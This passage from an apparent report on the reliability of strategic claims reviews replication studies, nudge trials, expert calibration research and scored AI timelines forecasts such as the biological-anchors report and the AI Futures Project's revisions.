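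The evidence on famous findings is less consistent. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from the 2015 psychology project and the two projects by Camerer and colleagues. On average, the papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap was largest among papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that forecasters had expected to fail also had more citations, so experts could apparently tell that some results their field cited heavily were weak. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they could not test this with their data.

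Larger datasets do not show the same pattern. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used 190 replications and statistics from about 45,000 articles, and found that citations were a weak and inconsistent guide to quality. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports no link between citations and replicability. In two other analyses of the 2015 psychology project, the papers that replicated had slightly more citations, though the difference could have been chance. Famous medical studies also did not do clearly worse than others. On balance, a claim's being surprising is some reason to doubt it, but its popularity is little reason to doubt or believe it.

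A high citation count is also a poor sign that a claim has survived testing. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced their citations by an average of 14%. Most researchers therefore go on citing a paper after it fails to replicate, and many readers will never hear about the failure.

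### Nudges in journals and in government

Strategic claims are usually advice, and advice may work less well when other people put it into practice. Behavioural scientists have measured this for nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, such as a simpler form or a reminder letter, that don't forbid anything or change financial incentives much. Early successes led governments to set up more than 200 "nudge units". Later results at scale were smaller than expected, as *Scaling Nudges* (2025) recounts.

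DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of two of the largest American nudge units for *RCTs to Scale* (2022). The records contained 126 suitable randomized trials with 23 million participants, including unpublished trials. Nudges in these government trials increased take-up of the encouraged behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the 8.7-point average in trials published in academic journals.

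DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. In the 2020 version of their study, the median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic studies and 10,006 in the government trials. With groups of only 484, they explain, a study can reliably detect only a large effect, so a preference for publishing significant results leads to published effects that are too large on average. More than four times as many academic papers had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it. The government trials, which the units recorded whatever the result, showed no such jump.

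Overstatement in the journals accounted for roughly 5 of the 7.3 points between the journal and government results. Most of the other 2 or so came from differences between the nudges themselves. Academics, for instance, more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on letters and emails. A strategist who takes advice from a small pilot or a single company's experience could see less benefit than expected for both reasons.

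The advice was still worth following, because the effect shrank but did not reverse. An average effect of 1.4 points is clearly above zero, and sending a better letter costs almost nothing. But the size of the overstatement surprised people who knew the research. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to guess the average effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points. Practitioners who worked on nudges guessed 1.95, perhaps because they had seen more of the trials that found no effect.

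### Is a failed replication a reversal?

Tyner and colleagues caution that a failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance, the effect may depend on circumstances that have changed, or the original study may have somewhat overestimated a real effect. These possibilities matter when using the 49.3% as a base rate.

If the original effects were as large as published, bad luck can explain only a small part of the failures, because about 93% of the SCORE replications should have succeeded given their average power. But studies designed to detect the published effect can easily miss a smaller one. With 545 participants, the median number in the replications, a study would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.25, but it would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the 40.4% of papers with no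 significant effect must therefore contain real effects that are smaller than published, though it is hard to tell how many. In the three earlier projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined, the effects in the failed replications averaged close to zero, which suggests that many of the originally claimed effects were very small or nonexistent.

Changed settings are harder to rule out. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of another country, and each choice would test a slightly different claim. In *Many Labs 2*, though, results varied much more between findings than between the places where researchers tested them, so differences in setting probably account for a minority of failures in psychology. Political claims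 may depend more on time and place. Even if a changed setting does explain a failure, anyone acting on a claim in a new setting needs it to be true there, not just in the original one.

The last explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to be lower when repeated. SCORE tested only positive findings, so some decline was expected for that reason alone. But this rule excluded few results, because when the team collected every relevant outcome from 200 papers, 89.6% were already significant. Most of the filtering had happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to print.

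Regression to the mean can make published effects shrink on replication even if the original researchers did nothing wrong. But readers still have trouble judging how far to believe a published effect, because they see only the findings that were selected for publication. People who hear mainly about strategic arguments striking enough to spread have a similar problem.

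## Expert judgment: how often confident strategists are right

Most of the claims in the medical and social-science audits started from data. Strategic claims more often start from a judgment about how companies, governments or researchers will behave, so the record of confident experts may be a closer comparison. One measure of that record is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove true. If a well-calibrated person calls 100 statements 90% likely, about 90 are true and 10 are false. A single mistake is therefore little evidence of poor calibration, and researchers need many judgments to measure it.

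### Overconfidence among national security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analyses more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four military colleges, including the US National War College, which officers usually attend when they reach the rank of colonel. In most classes more than 90% of the students took part, so the sample was not limited to people with a special interest in forecasting.

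Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Most answers were percentages, but in some classes randomly selected officials chose from phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain".

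Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time. When they gave a statement a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Of the statements they described in words as "almost certain", 32% were false. They were more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though Friedman cautions that the forecasting questions may have been harder.

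The officials did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman used the Brier score, the same squared-gap measure as in the contest to predict replications, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% scored worse than 0.25. For example, an overconfident person who says 90% about statements that are true 58% of the time scores 0.346 on them, but would score 0.244 by saying 60%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have done better by attaching less certainty to every judgment.

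About two minutes of training improved officials' estimates. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier classes had been overconfident and saw a chart of the results. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for 643 untrained officials (lower is better). About nine tenths of the improvement came from making less extreme estimates. The trained group would still have scored better by answering 50% throughout, and because each official took only one survey, the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

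The officials answered quickly and had little at stake, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition rather than considered decisions. People who publish strategic arguments have usually thought about them for much longer, so the study may be a better guide to a listener's first reaction to an argument than to its author's confidence.

### A tendency to believe the claim on offer

The officials made larger errors when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap was 22 points for statements they rated 10% likely, which were true 32% of the time.

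To check whether the wording of the questions had caused this, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and another the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 pairs of statements, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% in 244 pairs.

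Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The idea was plausible, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once instead of asking how likely one of them is.

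A strategic argument usually presents one claim and the reasons for it, so listeners can easily make the same mistake. A listener who gives a 70% chance to "voluntary pause commitments will slow the race" could separately estimate the chance that they will have no effect or speed it up. If the second estimate is 45%, the two add up to 115%, so at least one is too high.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

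The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts in the 1980s, when American specialists were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. He recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviet leaders towards repression, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards both could explain them. Tetlock decided to collect predictions before events happened, so that experts could not later adjust their views to fit the outcome.

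Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, puts the second figure at about 27%. Tetlock says that when experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

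On average, the experts barely beat assigning equal probability to all three outcomes, and they did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. They were not noticeably better in their own fields than in others. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and left out the easy cases where expertise would have shown.

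Tetlock rejects the popular conclusion that experts are useless. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited some of the forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen matters that change slowly. Still, the results suggest that expertise can help with some long-range questions, so discounting all expert claims equally would be too crude.

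Tetlock's experts differed most clearly in how they thought. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything, while foxes combined many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas, to use the terms he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend the big idea.

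Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock had asked experts in advance how likely an event was if their view of the world was right and how likely it was if that view was wrong, so he could calculate how much a surprise should change their confidence in that view. According to Collins, foxes changed theirs by about 59% of the calculated amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. For this reason, an argument that derives a whole strategy from one principle deserves some extra doubt, especially if its author has not changed any conclusions after being surprised.

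The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Listening to several people with conflicting big ideas is therefore much safer than relying on one of them.

Foxes, though, were especially prone to overestimating the chances of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them estimate how likely many specific scenarios were, involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they totaled 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes, because each detailed story made its outcome seem more likely. Scenarios can reveal possibilities that a strategist has missed, but imagining one vividly is not evidence that it will happen.

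### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found almost the opposite pattern. They studied 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa, written by 15 Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. One analyst, for example, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened.

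The analysts put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

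Leaving out vague forecasts may have improved these results slightly, but it does not explain them. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090. But strategic claims often resemble those vague forecasts more than the ones Mandel and Barnes could score.

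The analysts also worked under very different conditions from the people in the other two studies. A manager reviewed each forecast, often after the analyst consulted colleagues and outside experts, and analysts had to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and, as Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) points out, made their judgments alone. The Canadians received criticism of their reasoning, but intelligence organizations seldom keep systematic scores showing analysts how often they are right.

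The questions also differed. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, whereas Tetlock's experts did worst on long-range questions, often of five years or more. Many of the Canadian questions may also have been easy, since the analysts got perfect or nearly perfect scores on over half of them. Experts rated the questions for difficulty, but only afterwards, when a question can look easier than it was.

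Tetlock and Mellers add that the best teams in their Good Judgment Project scored about as well as the Canadians when forecasting over similar periods. The project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Its results suggest that short time frames and teamwork account for much of the Canadians' success, though nobody has separated their effects from those of management review. Friedman cites two smaller studies of intelligence work, with mixed results. In one, 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

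### Reading 90% as 60%

A calibration curve shows how often statements were true at each level of stated confidence. A listener can use it to correct a speaker's stated confidence, replacing it with the share of past statements at that level that proved true. The table applies this correction to the groups above.

| Who made the estimate | Stated chance | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 80% | 55% |
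| National security officials | 90% | 58% |
| National security officials | 95% | 62% |
| Tetlock's political experts | 85% | 65–70% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 80% | 75% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 95% | 85% |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 75% | 90% |

Friedman advises officials to put the chance of an outcome they consider likely closer to 60% than 90%, and the chance of one they consider unlikely closer to 40% than 10%. He recommends correcting other people's advice in the same way. Statements the officials were 95% sure of were true only seven percentage points more often than statements they were 80% sure of, so a listener should trust a very confident official only slightly more than a fairly confident one.

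There is some evidence that this curve applies beyond the military. Friedman told Dartmouth, in *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, that he had found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. But those groups were answering similar surveys, which differs from writing a carefully reviewed report.

### When to leave the correction out

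The Canadian analysts' forecasts needed a correction in the opposite direction. Mandel and Barnes calculated that raising forecasts of 75% to 90%, and forecasts of 90% to 100%, would have removed most of the remaining error. Someone who applied the officials' curve to a Canadian forecast of 90% would have given an almost certain event a probability not much above 50%. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations not to copy their adjustment before studying their own forecasts, and the same caution applies to Friedman's adjustment.

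Listeners can also correct for overconfidence twice by mistake. An author who knows about this bias may already have lowered an estimate from 90% to 70%, and lowering it again would discard information. If several advisers independently arrive at 70% from different kinds of evidence, their combined evidence can justify a higher figure. Tetlock says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that his team's formula turned 70% into roughly 85% in such cases, which helped the team win the tournament, though the formula sometimes failed badly. Agreement among five people who have all read the same persuasive essay does not justify such an increase, because their estimates are not independent.

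The chance that a confident claim is true also depends on how often claims of its kind are true. Suppose half the statements in a survey are true, and those that officials rate 90% likely are true 58% of the time. The rating then raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.4:1. If only one in five claims of another kind is true, the odds start at 1:4, and an equally informative rating raises the chance from 20% to only about 26%, so reading a 90% rating as a 58% chance would be far too generous.

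The best comparison for a strategic claim about AI therefore depends on how the claim was made. A sweeping claim about the next decade, from an author with a strong theory and no record of scored predictions, is more like the forecasts in Tetlock's book. A claim about what a particular government will do within six months, which sceptical colleagues have reviewed, is more like the Canadian reports.

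The choice makes a large difference to plans with several parts. The 2024 plan for buying time, for example, depends on four assumptions. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 41%. Correcting each 80% with the Good Judgment Project's curve lowers this to 32%, and the officials' curve lowers it to 9%. If the author is as underconfident as the Canadian analysts and each assumption really has a 90% chance, the figure rises to 66%.

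## AI forecasts scored against what happened

Many strategic claims about AI depend on timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. A ten-year plan for making AI safe is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in three years. Timelines are also among the few inputs to AI strategy that can be scored, because forecasts of computing power, test results or revenue can eventually be compared with the actual figures. The security officials and political experts in the earlier studies were overconfident on many kinds of question, while forecasts of technical progress in AI have more often erred by expecting too little.

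### The biological anchors report

A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, usually called "biological anchors", was one of the most influential AI timelines forecasts of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person and how fast the available computation was growing, then divided the gap by the growth rate to get a date. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

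Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra based several guesses on biology and weighted them by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another was the total computation that all animal brains performed during evolution.

Cotra measured the supply of computation as effective computation, which is the raw amount a developer can use multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much useful training. In 2020 the most advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, roughly a trillion times fewer than the estimated requirement.

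If effective computation grows g-fold a year, closing the gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Cotra's assumptions amounted to growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in about 22 years, or by 2042 counting from 2020. In later data, growth was about 10.7-fold a year, which would close it in about 12 years, or by 2032.

Cotra's median, around 2050, was later than either date and corresponds to average growth of only 2.5-fold a year over the same total increase. The calculation therefore simplifies her model, which averaged over many possible requirements, but it shows why the growth rate mattered so much. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by less than two years, whereas the error in the growth rate moved it by ten years.

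The growth figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data and projections from the research group Epoch. The assumed figure for raw computation is the total divided by the figure for algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

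Cotra's forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. About three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating progress in algorithms.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a leading 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold because she thought progress towards a human-level system would be slower, as researchers could not directly optimise a system that did not yet exist. Without that change, the calculation gives 18 years instead of 22, so the adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years of error. Much of the rest came from relying on evidence from an easy task. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks, where there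 is more room for improvement.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many would want to change her numbers. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Her original forecast of 2050 is still unresolved, but the growth assumption behind it has already failed, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

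### How much of the method survives

Alexander defends the method by arguing that its strangest parts worked. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed. Putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of 2030. Correcting the figure for algorithms alone shortens the estimate from 22 years to 13. The odd anchors barely distorted the result because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible guess.

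Alexander also credits some of the early critics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist worried mainly about the falling price of computing and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

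Critics of the defence reply that averaging removes random error but doesn't help when the guesses are unrelated to the answer. Tiny worms called nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor. The critics argue that an estimate like that is a reason to trust the method's other estimates less, even if the extremes happen to cancel. They also think Alexander underrates a change around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation on each answer. This sped up progress in a way the forecasting model did not cover, and it resembles the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

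Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander also passed on reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about AI in 2020.

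The defence is convincing on growth, where Epoch's data allow a direct check. It is weaker on the computation required, because nobody has yet built the system that Cotra was forecasting. The corrected model matches what other forecasters now expect, but there is no outcome to check it against. Cotra could also have been less confident without any new data, because the model treated important growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, as another early commenter, Marius Hobbhahn, pointed out. With a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for algorithms, the calculation would have given 22 years at the low end of the range and 13 at the high end.

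### What a forecasting tournament missed

Cotra's was a single forecast by one person, but a 2022 tournament allows a comparison between groups. Some of its 169 participants were experts in AI, climate, nuclear or biological risks, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

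Four of these concerned AI progress. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
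| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes are closely related, since a general acceleration in language models would raise all of them, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

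The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate all technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

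Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-run risk to humanity, so the results can't be used to judge whose view of that risk to trust.

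More recent scores are similar. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

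Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks they were only slightly early. The record of famous individual predictions looks worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The other four, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, overestimated what AI would do by the predicted date. Five cases are very few, and the site chose them for being loud, but they suggest that predictions that spread because they are dramatic may have a different bias from the average survey answer.

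### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing human ability during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later, because AI this capable could arrive decades after 2027 but only a little before it.

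| Date | Change in the group's forecasts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | A fully automated AI researcher likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research |

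The milestones differ from row to row, so the changes do not add up to a single series.

The December revision came more from fixing the model than from new evidence. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the earlier model ignored that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Under Eli Lifland's central assumptions, the new model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of those five years came from a smaller effect of early automation, and one each from revised assumptions, slower growth in computing and staff, and the computation that experiments use. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplified the new model, made deliberately conservative assumptions,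 and had a median of late 2032 for almost complete automation of AI research.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts in the opposite direction, bringing Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of this change rested on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems usually fail at it. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by a new model, he also cut the horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one. On a steady trend with 4-month doublings, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, although no measurement had established either the old requirement or the new one.

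Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%. A critique on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of software work was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

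In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect the arrival in 2027 of an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, if nobody deliberately slows development.

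This latest change depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up. The group also had other evidence, including several simple extrapolations that gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Someone who decided in December 2025 to abandon a plan for AI arriving early would have had reason to resume it within four months. The December corrections fixed real mistakes but moved the forecast away from what the same forecasters believe now. If an argument contains errors in both directions, correcting only those found so far can make its conclusion less accurate.

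### An earlier drift towards longer timelines

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an earlier shift in forecasts among people who worked on long-term risks. He recalled in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that a few years before, many of them had thought human-level AI was more likely than not to come soon, and some had wondered whether it was still worth starting a PhD in machine learning. Over the following three years, people became less confident in very early dates and in a sudden jump in ability.

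Garfinkel found little new evidence to explain the change, except that human-level AI had not yet arrived. Influential arguments for gradual progress could have appeared ten years earlier, and some had. He concluded that there must have been an "epistemic mishap", because either the earlier or the later views did not fit the evidence people had. He shared the newer views but did not rule out that they were the mistaken ones.

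One respondent remembered this differently. He said most people with a considered view in 2017 still held it, and the average had changed because newcomers held different views. Another respondent remembered it as Garfinkel did. Nobody can tell whose memory is right without forecasts recorded in 2017. If the shift did happen, both positions now look partly wrong. Human-level AI did not arrive before a student starting a PhD in 2017 could finish it, but progress after 2020 was faster than people with long timelines expected.

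### A test for changing one's mind too much

Forecasters may change direction often because they have poor judgment or because they are responding carefully to conflicting evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that distinguishes the two over many forecasts, even when no one knows what the evidence was or how strongly it should have counted.

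The test compares how much a probability moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

When a rational forecaster updates a probability, the expected squared change equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). This is because today's probability, p, must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, q. A forecaster who expects the probability to rise on average should already have raised it. Since the average of q is p, the expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the average of q² minus p². For example, suppose evidence will move a forecaster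 from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. The squared change is 0.3², or 0.09, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, then 40%, then 70% makes squared changes of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, for a total movement of 0.34. Uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The movement is more than eight times the reduction in uncertainty, though the two should be equal on average.

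That is still weak evidence of irrationality, because the two quantities have to match only on average, and a rational person who met strong but conflicting evidence could follow the same path. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single case. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, the threshold is 5 by their simplest method and 2.69 by a more refined one, but they believe the true threshold is about 1.31. The forecaster in the example would need roughly six more swings of 40 percentage points to reach 1.31.

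The test becomes informative with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found a modest excess: forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Still, advice to change one's mind less would not suit every kind of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

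The test cannot show whether the AI Futures Project changed its mind too often, because most of the group's headline figures are dates. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, which gives a scale for judging the size of a change. An expected date has no such limits, and a rational forecaster who thinks AI might arrive in 3 years or in 60 can move it by many years after one piece of news. To apply the test, the group would have to record probabilities for many questions at each update, such as the chance of full coding automation before 2030. The group accepted the underlying principle in a reply to a reader, saying that its uncertainty should fall on average but "could easily go up" in a particular year.

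### Which way the errors ran

People often treat scepticism about AI forecasts as a reason to expect less change. Cotra did this when she lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that, for him, erring on the side of caution meant somewhat longer timelines, and Lifland moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. By November 2026 both expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. Todd's early forecasts were too slow because he placed them between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster trend continued.

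These errors do not justify shifting every AI forecast toward faster progress. The most publicized predictions were mostly too early, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Forecasters mainly underestimated AI capabilities and revenue. These underestimates also come from a few years of unusually rapid progress, so they are far from independent.

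Doubting a model moves a listener back towards what they would have believed without it, which may be an earlier or later date. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is worthless. If the listener would otherwise have said 20%, their combined estimate is 41%. If they would otherwise have said 60%, it is 53%, so doubting the model raises their estimate above the model's 50%. Forecasts of little change in AI capabilities have been less accurate than most of the forecasts they were meant to correct.

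## Strategic positions that were given up

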